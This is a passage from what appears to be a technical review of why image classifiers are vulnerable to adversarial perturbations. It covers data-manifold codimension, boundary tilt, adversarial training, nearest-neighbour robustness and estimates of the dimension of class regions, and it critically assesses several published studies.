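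Starting weights also matter in other kinds of network. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, studied mainly graph neural networks, which classify linked items. They derived an upper limit on the damage an attack can do, and this limit rises with the size of the starting weights. In their experiments, the choice of starting weights changed robustness by up to 50%. However, in its simplest form, the limit at least doubles with each pass through the training data, so it soon becomes too loose to predict anything. It also doesn't distinguish the directions that the data use from the rest.

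### Does adversarial training remove the tilt?

In the first worked example, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can fool the tilted classifier on every point but can't fool the upright one at all. Adversarial training at that budget should therefore remove the tilt.

In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) estimated how far adversarial examples lie from the image manifold for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They approximated the manifold with a VAE-GAN and measured the L2 distance between each adversarial example and its reconstruction. On all three datasets, this distance was smaller for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary networks, and stronger attacks during training reduced it further.

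This fits the tilting account, but the measurement could have another explanation. A VAE-GAN tends to smooth away fine detail, so it reproduces a smooth change better than a noisy one, whether or not the smooth change stays on the manifold. Kim and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt, but they tested this directly only in two dimensions, with two normally distributed classes. In that test, the ordinary network's boundary leaned along the direction of low variance. Adversarial training straightened the boundary, and training with a stronger attack straightened it more.

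They also found that CIFAR-10 networks whose gradients better identified the pixels that matter for classification tended to have lower test accuracy. We would expect some loss of accuracy if the tilting is type 1, as in the second worked example, where straightening the boundary means giving up the information in $x_2$.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, studied why the gradients of robust networks highlight features that people recognise, whereas those of ordinary networks look like noise. Their explanation is that robust networks respond less to changes off the manifold than to changes along it. For small random noise $u$ with a perpendicular part $u_{\mathrm{off}}$, they prove that

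$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\mathrm{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \;\to\; \frac{\|\nabla_{\mathrm{off}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2},$$

where $f$ is one of the network's output probabilities and $\nabla_{\mathrm{off}} f$ is the part of its gradient perpendicular to the manifold. If off-manifold noise accounts for little of the network's response, the gradient must lie mostly along the manifold.

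They tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using an autoencoder to estimate the tangent directions. They made the networks robust in several ways, including adversarial training and a penalty on the length of the gradient, and varied the strength of each. The results followed the same pattern for each method:

- With little or no robust training, the network reacted more to noise off the manifold than to noise along it.
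- As robust training became stronger, the reaction to off-manifold noise fell steadily, while the reaction to on-manifold noise stayed about the same.
- With very strong robust training, the reaction to on-manifold noise fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

The gradients looked most natural at intermediate penalty strengths. Srinivas and colleagues suggest why a gradient penalty would reduce sensitivity off the manifold first. The penalty applies equally in all directions, but the network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart. The network can become less sensitive off the manifold without increasing the training loss. They don't have a rigorous proof, and the argument doesn't cover low-variance directions that carry information about the label.

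These results support treating off-manifold robustness and test accuracy as separate, at least up to a point. But the experiments used random noise, which affects a network much less than an attack does, and compared perturbations of a fixed size. If on- and off-manifold noise had the same length, equal reactions would mean only that the gradient had as small a component along the manifold as a random direction has. A network could therefore react less to off-manifold noise and still have a gradient almost perpendicular to the manifold.

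### What remains unproved for deep networks

Tanay and Griffin offer the extension to deep networks only as a hypothesis, and Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem. Curvature matters because a direction that is perpendicular to the manifold at one point may be tangent to it at another. On a circle, for instance, the horizontal direction is normal at the rightmost point and tangent at the top. Data on the circle span the whole plane, so training can change every weight. The images in CIFAR-10 may likewise have a low intrinsic dimension and still leave no direction completely unused. (How much the number of unused directions matters is a separate question.)

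The proof for two-layer networks doesn't carry over to convolutional networks. A filter in the first layer often covers only 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, so it has 27 weights, and it scans every part of every image. Small patches of photographs vary in all 27 directions, so all the first-layer weights get trained, although directions with very little variance may still train slowly.

*Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for a simple two-layer convolutional network. In its model, some patches of an image contain one of a few basic patterns and the others contain noise. When the starting weights are small enough, the trained filters concentrate on about as many directions as there are patterns, even when the noise makes the data vary in many more. This agrees with the finding that networks with small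 starting weights keep little weight in useless directions, but the paper doesn't test the network's robustness to attacks.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, 2021) proposes a model in which the decision boundary can curve. Early in training, the boundary moves very close to the image manifold. Later it develops shallow bulges, or dimples, that put each training image on the correct side. Because the dimples are shallow, a short step off the manifold is enough to cross the boundary. In this model, adversarial training mainly makes the dimples deeper.

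Recent measurements confirm that the boundaries of deep networks can't simply be tilted planes. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched, for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, for the shortest change that altered a network's answer. They repeated the search, keeping each new change perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until they had about 50 directions. A linear classifier with ten classes has at most nine flat boundaries around any image, so the search would have run out of directions after nine. In an ordinarily trained network, all of these directions led to a nearby boundary, and the distance grew only slowly from one to the next.

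Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter and moved them farther from the images. Distance and curvature depended much more on the training method than on the network's design or test accuracy. This fits poorly with the idea that closeness to the boundary is mainly a symptom of overfitting. Paiton and colleagues leave the connection with overfitting to future work.

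## Why does high codimension give an attacker more room?

A classifier can have perfect accuracy and still give weight to directions in which the data never vary. One such direction may not help an attacker much, but image datasets have hundreds or thousands of them, and an attacker can make a small change in every one at once.

### Three thousand unused coordinates

Suppose the coordinate $x_1$ is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and a linear classifier gives it a weight of 1. The inputs have 3,000 more coordinates that are zero throughout the data, and the classifier gives each a weight of 0.1. The score on real data is equal to $x_1$, so the classifier makes no errors.

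To fool it, an attacker has to bring the score of a positive input down from 1 to 0. The shortest L2 change is the score divided by the length of the weight vector. The smallest L-infinity change is the score divided by the sum of the weights:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+3000\times 0.1^2}}\approx 0.18, \qquad \frac{1}{1+3000\times 0.1}\approx 0.003.$$

Without the unused coordinates, both distances would be 1. Bortolussi and Sanguinetti argue that this kind of accumulation makes attacks easy to find when the data manifold has a low dimension. A step off the manifold typically combines several normal directions with large weights, so it changes the score a lot.

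How quickly the distances shrink depends on how the size of each unused weight changes as the number of unused weights grows. The table compares weights of 0.1 each with equal weights whose combined length is always 1, which is roughly their combined length under standard initialization.

| Unused coordinates | L2, weights of 0.1 | L-infinity, weights of 0.1 | L2, combined length 1 | L-infinity, combined length 1 |
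|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| 300 | 0.50 | 0.032 | 0.71 | 0.055 |
| 3,000 | 0.18 | 0.0033 | 0.71 | 0.018 |

If the combined length of the unused weights is fixed, adding coordinates doesn't change the L2 distance but keeps reducing the L-infinity distance. If those weights were zero, both distances would stay at 1 however many coordinates were added.

### The boundary farthest from the data

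Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe the decision axis as the best boundary a classifier could have. A point lies on this axis if a ball expanding around it touches two classes at once when it first reaches the data manifold. The reach is the shortest distance from the data to the axis. If the attacker's budget is smaller than the reach, a classifier with this boundary is correct throughout the tube.

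The CIRCLES dataset has two concentric circles with radii of 1 and 3. Its decision axis consists of every point that is 2 from the centre as measured in the circles' plane, whatever its other coordinates are. The PLANES dataset has two flat squares, 20 units on a side and 2 units apart, and its decision axis lies halfway between them. The reach is 1 in both cases, and adding empty coordinates doesn't change it. A robust classifier therefore exists at every codimension, and the difficulty is finding it through training.

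### How much of the tube do the balls cover?

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to give the right label in a ball around each training point. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model it as a learner that is always correct inside these balls but may give any label outside them. They then ask how much of the tube around the data manifold the balls cover.

For $n$ training points on a manifold $M$ of dimension $k$, with balls and tube both of radius $\epsilon$, the covered share is at most

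$$\frac{V_d}{V_{d-k}}\cdot\frac{\epsilon^k\, n}{\mathrm{vol}(M)}.$$

Here $V_j$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $j$ dimensions, and $\epsilon$ must be small enough that the tube doesn't intersect itself. For a fixed number of training points, the bound falls to zero as the codimension grows.

The calculation is short for a flat two-dimensional manifold. Place the training points on a square grid with spacing $\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon$, so that no point on the manifold is more than $\epsilon$ from one of them. Each training point then accounts for an area of $2\epsilon^2$. The tube over that area has a volume of $2\epsilon^2 \cdot V_{d-2}\,\epsilon^{d-2}$, and the ball has a volume of $V_d\,\epsilon^d$. Since $V_d = (2\pi/d)\,V_{d-2}$, the balls cover at most

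$$\frac{V_d}{2V_{d-2}} = \frac{\pi}{d}$$

of the tube. That is 31% at $d = 10$ and 0.3% at $d = 1{,}000$, even though the balls cover the whole manifold in both cases.

Covering the tube takes far more balls than covering the manifold. About 200 grid points are enough to cover one of the squares in PLANES. Based on volume alone, covering the square's tube of radius 1 with balls of radius 1 would take at least 640 balls at $d = 10$ and 64,000 at $d = 1{,}000$.

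The coverage is so low because nearly all of a high-dimensional tube's volume lies close to its surface. At $d = 1{,}000$, half the volume of a tube of radius 1 is more than 0.999 from the manifold. At that distance, a ball of radius 1 around a training point extends only about 0.04 in the tangent directions.

Volume can therefore be a misleading measure of the attacker's opportunities. At a fixed distance $h$ from a flat manifold, a ball of radius 1 centered on the manifold covers a patch of radius $\sqrt{1-h^2}$, whatever the codimension. If every point on the manifold is within 0.5 of a training point, the balls around the training points cover the whole tube out to a distance of 0.87, whether $d$ is 10 or 1,000. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's sampling conditions also depend on the intrinsic dimension and not on the number of coordinates. The covered share vanishes for a tube as thick as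 the balls, but not for a slightly thinner one.

### Why nearest neighbours need fewer examples

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the label of the closest training point. Moving the input in a direction in which the data don't vary has no effect on that label. For example, if all the data have a zero in some coordinate, changing that coordinate of the input by $h$ adds $h^2$ to its squared distance from every training point, so the closest one stays the same.

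Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare this classifier with the ball-based learner on two parallel flat manifolds that are 2 apart. Let $\delta$ be the largest distance from any point on the manifold to a training point of its class. Move an input $\epsilon$ towards the other class. Its nearest correct training point is at most $\sqrt{\epsilon^2+\delta^2}$ away, while any wrong one is at least $2-\epsilon$ away. The nearest-neighbour classifier is therefore correct if

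$$\delta \le 2\sqrt{1-\epsilon}.$$

The ball-based learner needs the input to fall inside a ball of radius 1, which requires

$$\delta \le \sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}.$$

At a budget of 0.5, the training points can be 1.41 away for nearest neighbours but only 0.87 away for the ball-based learner. The number of points needed to cover a $k$-dimensional manifold grows as $1/\delta^k$, so the ball-based learner needs more points by a factor of about

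$$\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{1+\epsilon}}\right)^k,$$

which is at least $2^{k/2}$. For $k = 20$ and a budget of 0.5, the factor is about 18,000. The gap is exponential in the intrinsic dimension, and the codimension doesn't appear in it.

A nearest-neighbour classifier would still need an impossible amount of data at that intrinsic dimension. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's grid needs about $10^{27}$ training points to cover a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 10 so that every point in the cube is within distance 1 of a training point.

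The comparison also depends heavily on letting the ball-based learner behave arbitrarily outside its balls. When $\delta$ is too large, some inputs in the tube fall outside every ball, and the proof assumes that the learner misclassifies them. A trained network has to draw some boundary between the balls, and it may well draw a sensible one. The nearest-neighbour classifier is correct inside all of the balls, so it is also a ball-based learner. The theorem therefore compares the worst classifier that satisfies the guarantee with a much better one that also does. It shows that correctness in the balls isn't enough to ensure robustness, but it doesn't show that adversarial training produces a bad classifier.

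### Robustness on CIRCLES and PLANES

On CIRCLES, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attacked ordinarily trained networks with the one-step fast gradient sign method and with the basic iterative method, which takes up to 30 small steps. Averaged over 20 retrained networks, robustness to both attacks fell steadily as the codimension rose. Another optimiser gave the same trend with less variation between networks. The networks had 100 hidden units, which is more than enough to represent a nearly perfect boundary, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the decline. (The attack steps were nearly perpendicular to the circles, though in high codimension random steps are too.)

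On PLANES, they trained networks adversarially using PGD with an L2 budget of 1. The training points formed a grid on each square, and the test points lay at the centres of the grid cells, as far as possible from the training points. The two guarantees above give the following largest safe budgets for their three training sets:

| Training points | Distance from test point to nearest training point | Ball-based guarantee | Nearest-neighbour guarantee |
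|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1,682 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 6,498 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

With 450 training points, the attacks still found mistakes at budgets below 1, and the budget they needed fell as the codimension rose. Larger training sets made the networks more robust, especially at low codimension. But even with 6,498 points, adversarially trained networks were less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450, which classified every attacked input correctly at every codimension.

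Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attribute the decline to the shrinking share of the tube that the balls cover, but that can't be the whole explanation. In the smallest training set, every test point is already on the edge of the nearest balls, so a perpendicular step of any length takes it outside them, whatever the codimension. But the number of perpendicular directions in which the network might have a nearby mistake does grow with codimension.

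In a follow-up experiment, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) replaced the balls with larger regions. The training attack could move each input anywhere closer to that input than to any training point from another class. Robustness on PLANES was measured as accuracy averaged over all budgets up to a maximum, so a perfect score is 1. As the codimension rose from 10 to 500, the new method's score fell from 0.99 to 0.92, and that of standard adversarial training fell from 0.94 to 0.87. Replacing the balls improved robustness by 0.05 at both codimensions, but both methods lost 0.07, which also suggests that the balls are not the cause of the loss.

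Some of the remaining mistakes may lie inside the balls, where PGD failed to find them during training. On a two-dimensional version of PLANES, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found that adversarial training had made the loss almost flat around the data. PGD made little progress there because its steps depended on the size of the gradient. The other two attacks, which ignore the gradient's size, were more effective.

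### Attacks aimed at the wrong classifier

The nearest-neighbour results call for some caution because the attacked inputs were designed to fool networks. This matters less than usual for CIRCLES and PLANES, because the unused coordinates don't affect which training point is nearest and the sampling guarantee applies to every attack, including one designed for this classifier. In PLANES, each training point also has a counterpart of the other class directly opposite it, so the nearest-neighbour boundary coincides with the decision axis over the squares.

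No such guarantee is available for MNIST. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell first tested nearest neighbours there on images designed to fool Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Nearest neighbours did about as well as the network up to an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the budget used in training. At 0.5, the network classified none of the images correctly, while nearest neighbours classified 78% correctly.

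That 78% can't be a robust accuracy. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any digit into the same uniform grey square. A classifier gives that square only one label, so its robust accuracy can't exceed about 11%, the share of the most common digit.

They then designed an attack for nearest neighbours. It repeatedly finds the training images closest to an image and moves the image away from those in its own class and towards those in other classes. This attack did fool nearest neighbours, but the adversarially trained network resisted it.

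Some of the successful images had started to look like digits from the new class. In one case, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell judged that most people would see an 8, while the network still answered 0 with 91% confidence. If the true label of such an image has changed, it isn't an adversarial example for nearest neighbours, and the network's unchanged answer is a mistake. They suggest that nearest neighbours may be closer to the human boundary between digits, but they support this only with examples and didn't measure how often people agreed.

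On MNIST, the 2019 method reached 76.3% accuracy at a budget of 0.4, compared with 2.6% for Mądry and colleagues' network, which had been trained only for budgets up to 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the two methods had the same average score, 0.29. The 2019 method was more robust to large changes but less accurate on unaltered images.

### The dimension-gap theorem

Haldar and colleagues study what ordinary training does, which the results on balls and nearest neighbours don't describe. They prove that a two-layer ReLU network whose training has converged can classify new data correctly and still be vulnerable to off-manifold changes. They also prove that these changes become arbitrarily small in the L-infinity norm as the codimension grows.

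The data come in $q$ clusters. The cluster centres have length $\sqrt{k}$ in a $k$-dimensional space and are nearly perpendicular to one another. Individual points stay close to their centre. A distance-preserving map places the points in $d$ dimensions, and each cluster then receives a random shift with variance $\tau^2$ in every coordinate, where $\tau^2$ must be at most of order $k/d$. Each point also has a little noise of its own.

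Let $c$ be the smaller class's share of the clusters. With high probability, there is an off-manifold change $z$ that reverses the network's answer and satisfies

$$\|z\|_2 = O\!\left(\frac{k}{c\sqrt{q(d-k)\tau^2}}\right), \qquad \|z\|_\infty = O\!\left(\frac{k\sqrt{\log(2(d-k))}}{c\,(d-k)\,\tau}\right).$$

If $\tau^2 = k/d$, the L2 bound levels off at about $\sqrt{k/q}\,/c$ as $d$ grows, while the L-infinity bound falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{d}$. The linear example behaves the same way when its unused weights have a fixed combined length. The L2 bound for on-manifold changes levels off at a similar size, so high codimension doesn't make off-manifold attacks especially small in the L2 norm.

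Real image data is far from meeting the theorem's conditions. Taken literally, the theorem's constants require an intrinsic dimension above 90,000 even with two clusters, because the shifts must be large enough for one condition and small enough for another. Haldar and colleagues estimate the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 at between 9 and 32. The theorem is better read as a description of how vulnerability scales than as a guarantee about any network in use.

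Simulations with smaller dimensions followed the predicted trends. With an intrinsic dimension of 100, the L2 change needed to cut accuracy to 10% fell and then levelled off as coordinates were added. Raising the intrinsic dimension while keeping 2,000 coordinates made the networks more robust. Starting from weights a hundred times smaller helped only slightly, unlike in Melamed and colleagues' experiments, because here training itself gives weight to the shifts.

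Unrestricted attacks also pointed less along the manifold as the number of coordinates rose. This is weak evidence for the theory, because random noise does the same.

### Grey borders and larger photographs

Haldar and colleagues raised the codimension of MNIST images by adding grey borders. A border three pixels wide increases the number of coordinates from 784 to 1,156 without changing the distance between any two images. Because a border pixel has the same value in every image, its weight only adds the same constant to a neuron's input for every training image. But an attacker can change the pixel, which changes the neuron's input and can change the network's score.

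Wider borders made convolutional networks less robust. The L2 change needed to fool them fell and then levelled off, as the theory predicts. L-infinity attacks also became more effective on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but, unlike the L2 result, this is partly because the same limit per pixel allows a larger total change when there are more pixels.

They also trained ResNet-18 networks to distinguish dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at three sizes. The number of coordinates rose from 12,288 at 64 by 64 pixels to 49,152 at 128 by 128 and 307,200 at 320 by 320. The estimated intrinsic dimension hardly changed. One method gave 12 at every size, and another gave estimates that rose from 28.9 to 31.3. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy, but those trained on larger images were more vulnerable to L-infinity PGD.

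This is consistent with the dimension-gap account, but changing the image size affects more than the codimension. Larger photographs contain fine textures that shrinking removes, and some of those textures may help identify the class. A network that learns to rely on them could become more vulnerable for that reason, even if the attack uses no truly empty direction. The border experiment separates these explanations better because a grey border adds no information.

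### Room for attacks, but no guarantee of them

These results support the claim that high codimension gives an attacker more options. Training data don't determine a classifier's outputs off the manifold. With more normal directions, errors can arise in more places, and an attacker can combine more small changes.

The claim that high codimension makes attacks inevitable is much stronger. Bortolussi and Sanguinetti cite a proof that, under simplifying conditions, any high-dimensional classifier is vulnerable when the data distribution is low-dimensional. Without such conditions, this claim is false. In the first example, setting the 3,000 unused weights to zero gives a classifier that no change to the unused coordinates can fool.

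Pal and colleagues constructed a provably robust classifier for a broader case, data that lie near several low-dimensional linear subspaces. The classifier's certified safe regions can extend without limit in some directions. They assume the training data lie exactly on the subspaces and acknowledge that real datasets may not have this structure.

Training can also make a network less sensitive in directions the data don't use. Melamed and colleagues proved that smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights do this for a two-layer network, even when the codimension is high. Haldar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training works by closing the gap between the dimension of the data and that of the input space, because the altered training inputs spread out in every direction around the data. They add that data with so many dimensions require many more observations, which fits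 Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's results on covering the tube around the data manifold.

High codimension isn't necessary for adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues' spheres have a codimension of 1, and their networks still made mistakes close to typical points. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) points out that removing unused directions by reducing the data to their principal components doesn't make networks robust in practice, though it should if those directions were the main cause of vulnerability.

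One explanation is that training learns low-variance features slowly. For example, a classifier can tell most birds from insects by wing length, which varies a lot. But the smallest birds overlap with the largest insects, so the classifier also needs to check for a beak. The direction with the largest variance limits the step size that training can safely use. If the beak feature has a ten-thousandth of the variance of wing length, training adjusts its weight roughly ten thousand times more slowly. The classifier can therefore reach full accuracy long before its boundary has moved to a safe distance from the data.

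Longer training made their networks much more robust without changing the codimension. So did second-order optimisers, which adjust the step to the curvature in each direction. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the input dimension rises, but they leave open whether the main cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

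## Does dimension predict how vulnerable real networks are?

A network's input dimension partly predicts how vulnerable it is, but the size of the effect depends on how one measures the attack. Robust networks also tend to assign each class a region of lower effective dimension, though that dimension may be little more than another measure of robustness.

### The same pictures at four sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank three collections of large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels square, so the input dimension ranged from 12,288 to 480,000. VegSeed has photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, and Food-30 has photographs of 30 kinds of food. ResynthDB has images from ten AI image generators, and the task is to identify which generator made each image.

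At each size they trained three convolutional networks (MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50) and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Each came in four versions, for a total of 192 networks: ordinary, adversarially trained, and two that clean up the image first, by JPEG compression or by denoising. The attack followed the gradient until the label changed. For each network they report the mean squared error (the average squared change per pixel value) that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

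From 64 to 400 pixels, this error fell by a factor of 15 on VegSeed, 6 on Food-30 and 23 on ResynthDB for the most robust network at each size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as dimension rises.

But the error is an average, and the largest images have 39 times as many inputs as the smallest. The total L2 length of a change is

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{d \times \mathrm{MSE}},$$

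so it shrinks only if the error falls by more than a factor of 39. Converting the figures for the most robust networks gives these lengths:

| Dataset | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.93 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The trend mostly reverses when the adversarial change is measured by its total length. On Food-30, the change was at least as long at 400 pixels as at 64 for all 12 convolutional networks. On ResynthDB, it was shorter at 400 pixels for 7 of the 12, all of them MobileNets or ResNet-50s. For the adversarially trained MobileNet, it fell from 0.93 to 0.32.

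Total length isn't a neutral measure either, because larger images are longer vectors. In the pixel-copying example of Shafahi and colleagues, the best achievable L2 robustness grows in proportion to the image's width. By that standard, increasing the width from 64 to 400 pixels should make the change 6.25 times as long, but the actual lengths grew by factors of only 1.6, 2.6 and 1.3. Relative to image size, then, the networks did become more fragile, by a factor of between 2.4 and 4.8. This relative measure is probably also the better guide to whether a person would notice the change.

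A theory of untrained networks predicts a steeper decline. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard designs, the sum of the absolute gradient coordinates grows as $\sqrt{d}$ at initialization. If the gradient is spread evenly over the pixels, the L2 length of the perturbation needed stays constant and the perturbation's mean squared error falls 39-fold. For the most robust networks, the fall is not that large on any of the three datasets. The same paper argues that higher resolution should help a classifier because neighbouring pixels become more alike.

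The CLIP classifiers are a useful control because they resize every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so the network always receives 150,528 numbers, and its image encoder stays fixed. The error for the ordinary CLIP classifier on Food-30 still fell by a factor of 6.5, close to the 7.8 for the ordinary ResNet-50. The network's own input dimension can't have caused that fall, but finer detail in the pictures or the attacker's greater freedom to alter them may have.

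### Tighter classes and the concentration theorems

Concentration theorems would predict rising vulnerability if images were spread out widely enough. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this by fitting a box around each class, lined up with the class's principal components. They describe the box's volume $V$ by

$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln V}{d},$$

which makes $e^{-\lambda}$ the typical length of a side. On VegSeed, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96, so the typical side shrank from 0.45 to 0.05.

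For classes this tight, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees adversarial examples only above a mean squared error of roughly $\lambda/\pi$, which is 0.25 at 32 pixels and 0.93 at 96. The attacks needed less than 0.001, so the theorem can't explain why these networks are vulnerable.

The boxes probably look tighter than they should. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made about 30,000 altered copies per class to have enough images, but a 96-pixel image has 27,648 inputs. A sample barely larger than the number of inputs badly underestimates the smallest variances. For normally distributed data, this error alone would add about 0.4 to $\lambda$ at 96 pixels but only 0.03 at 32 pixels.

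Most of the tightness also comes from the images as a whole, not from the separate classes. A box around the whole VegSeed collection already has a $\lambda$ of 2.31 at 96 pixels. A robust classifier needs classes that are far apart as well as compact, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider that condition generally intractable to check for real images.

### The region a network assigns to a class

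Salvatore and colleagues measure the classifier instead of the data. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as all the inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence:

$$\{x \in [0,1]^d : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}.$$

Despite the name, this is a different object from the data manifold, since it may include inputs that look like nothing at all.

To sample it, they start from an image of random noise, follow the gradient that raises the network's confidence in the class, and stop when that confidence reaches 90%. They repeat this up to a million times. They then estimate the dimension of the samples, mainly with the participation ratio, which is high when the samples vary about equally in many directions.

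| Network | Inputs | Participation ratio of class regions | Participation ratio of natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images of cats | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, ordinary training | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

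A second estimator, which uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gives a dimension of at least 500 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for natural images. For the ImageNet networks, the researchers lowered the confidence threshold to 80%. CLIP scores how well an image matches a piece of text, so they instead required a similarity of 0.6, twice what a real photograph typically gets. A string of gibberish produced a region with as many dimensions as "a photo of a bedroom" did.

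Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, the participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, although nobody had trained the networks to lower it. ImageNet networks showed the same trend. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the region for deer had a participation ratio of only 80. Samples from that region looked like deer, while samples from high-dimensional regions looked like noise.

However, the relationship is loose. One network with 43% robust accuracy had a participation ratio of 3,016 for the frog class, only slightly below that of a network with no robustness.

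A lower dimension also doesn't mean that the region lines up with the data. Even in the most robust networks, the region's main directions of variation overlapped with those of natural images only slightly more than chance. Paiton and colleagues found a similar mismatch near the decision boundary. For eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, adversarial training made the wrong classes around an image more varied, and the team judged these wrong classes less related to what the image showed.

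### Distance to an ellipsoid

Salvatore and colleagues argue that high-dimensional class regions cause adversarial examples because such regions pass close to every image. They support this with a toy model in which the region is an ellipsoid of dimension $k$, placed at random in a cube of dimension $d$. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is approximately

$$\frac{d-k}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{k}{6}} - R\right\}^2,$$

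where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, and nothing about the ellipsoid can reduce it there. The second term counts how far the point lies beyond the surface in the remaining directions.

For a 20-dimensional ellipsoid among 3,072 inputs, the squared distance is about 509. Salvatore and colleagues chose radii between 6 and 30 to match the estimated volume of the ordinary network's region. With these radii, the formula gives a squared distance of about 11 at full dimension, and their simulation gives about 50. The formula's result is lower because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. The corresponding distances are about 3 and 7, both longer than the 1.7 that an attacker can move with a budget of 8/255.

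Size matters as much as dimension in this model. A ball of radius 1 has the full 3,072 dimensions, but its squared distance from a random point is about 468, almost as large as that of the 20-dimensional ellipsoid.

Targeted attacks, which aim for one chosen wrong class, give some support to the claim that every class is close to every image. On the most robust networks of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, reaching a chosen class took a change about 1.9 times as large as reaching any wrong class for 64-pixel images, and 1.5 to 2 times as large for 400-pixel images.

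### What does the participation ratio measure here?

Strictly speaking, the dimension of a perceptual manifold can't vary between networks. A network's confidence changes continuously with its input, so if it gives an image 95% confidence, it gives every sufficiently close image more than 90%. Every non-empty perceptual manifold therefore contains a 3,072-dimensional region, whether or not the network is robust.

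Only an effective dimension, which describes the region's shape, can differ. This weakens the argument that, because volume grows exponentially with dimension, ordinary networks accept exponentially more images than people do. The participation ratio doesn't depend on size, so doubling a region's width in every direction leaves the ratio unchanged while multiplying the volume by $2^{3072}$.

The comparison with natural images is also uneven, because it sets everything a network accepts against a sample of photographs. People would still recognise a cat under faint noise, so the set of images that people call cats has full dimension too. (Faint noise would hardly change its participation ratio, though.)

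A more serious problem is that the samples start as noise, which varies equally in every direction. Before any optimisation, a million noise images with 3,072 inputs have a participation ratio of about 3,063. With 150,528 inputs, the ratio is about 130,800. Salvatore and colleagues report nearly the same values for ordinarily trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The simplest explanation is that these networks reach the required confidence (90% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on ImageNet) after the samples have moved only a short distance, so the samples keep the spread of the noise.

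That is still a finding about the networks, since it means that almost any noise image is close to an image they confidently classify as "cat". But it makes one of the tests less independent than it seems. Salvatore and colleagues found that the squared distance from noise to the region rose from near zero to about 600 as the participation ratio fell. If short moves preserve the noise's spread and long moves destroy it, distance and participation ratio will be linked whatever the region's true shape.

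They checked that distances measured from photographs closely track those measured from noise, so the distances are relevant to real attacks. Starting the dimension estimate from photographs as well would show how much of the estimate is due to starting from noise.

The confidence threshold may also exaggerate the contrast. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks often give test images at least 95% confidence, while robust networks give correctly classified ones only 60 to 70%. A 90% threshold is far above the usual confidence of robust networks, so their samples have to move further to reach it.

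A different measure of the same kind of region reverses the relationship. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) took random flat slices through a training image and searched each for an input that the network would assign to another class. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so if the search first succeeds when slices have 20 dimensions, the region is counted as having 3,052. Regions in a well-trained CIFAR-10 network all had more than 3,000 dimensions, in line with the later estimate. But networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise and other image corruptions, and the dimension rose as the training set grew.

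The two studies needn't contradict each other. Fort and colleagues tested corruptions rather than adversarial attacks, and their measure depends on how much of the view from the starting image a region fills. Lower dimension goes with greater robustness for one estimator and one kind of robustness, but not as a general rule.

### Data, training or superposition?

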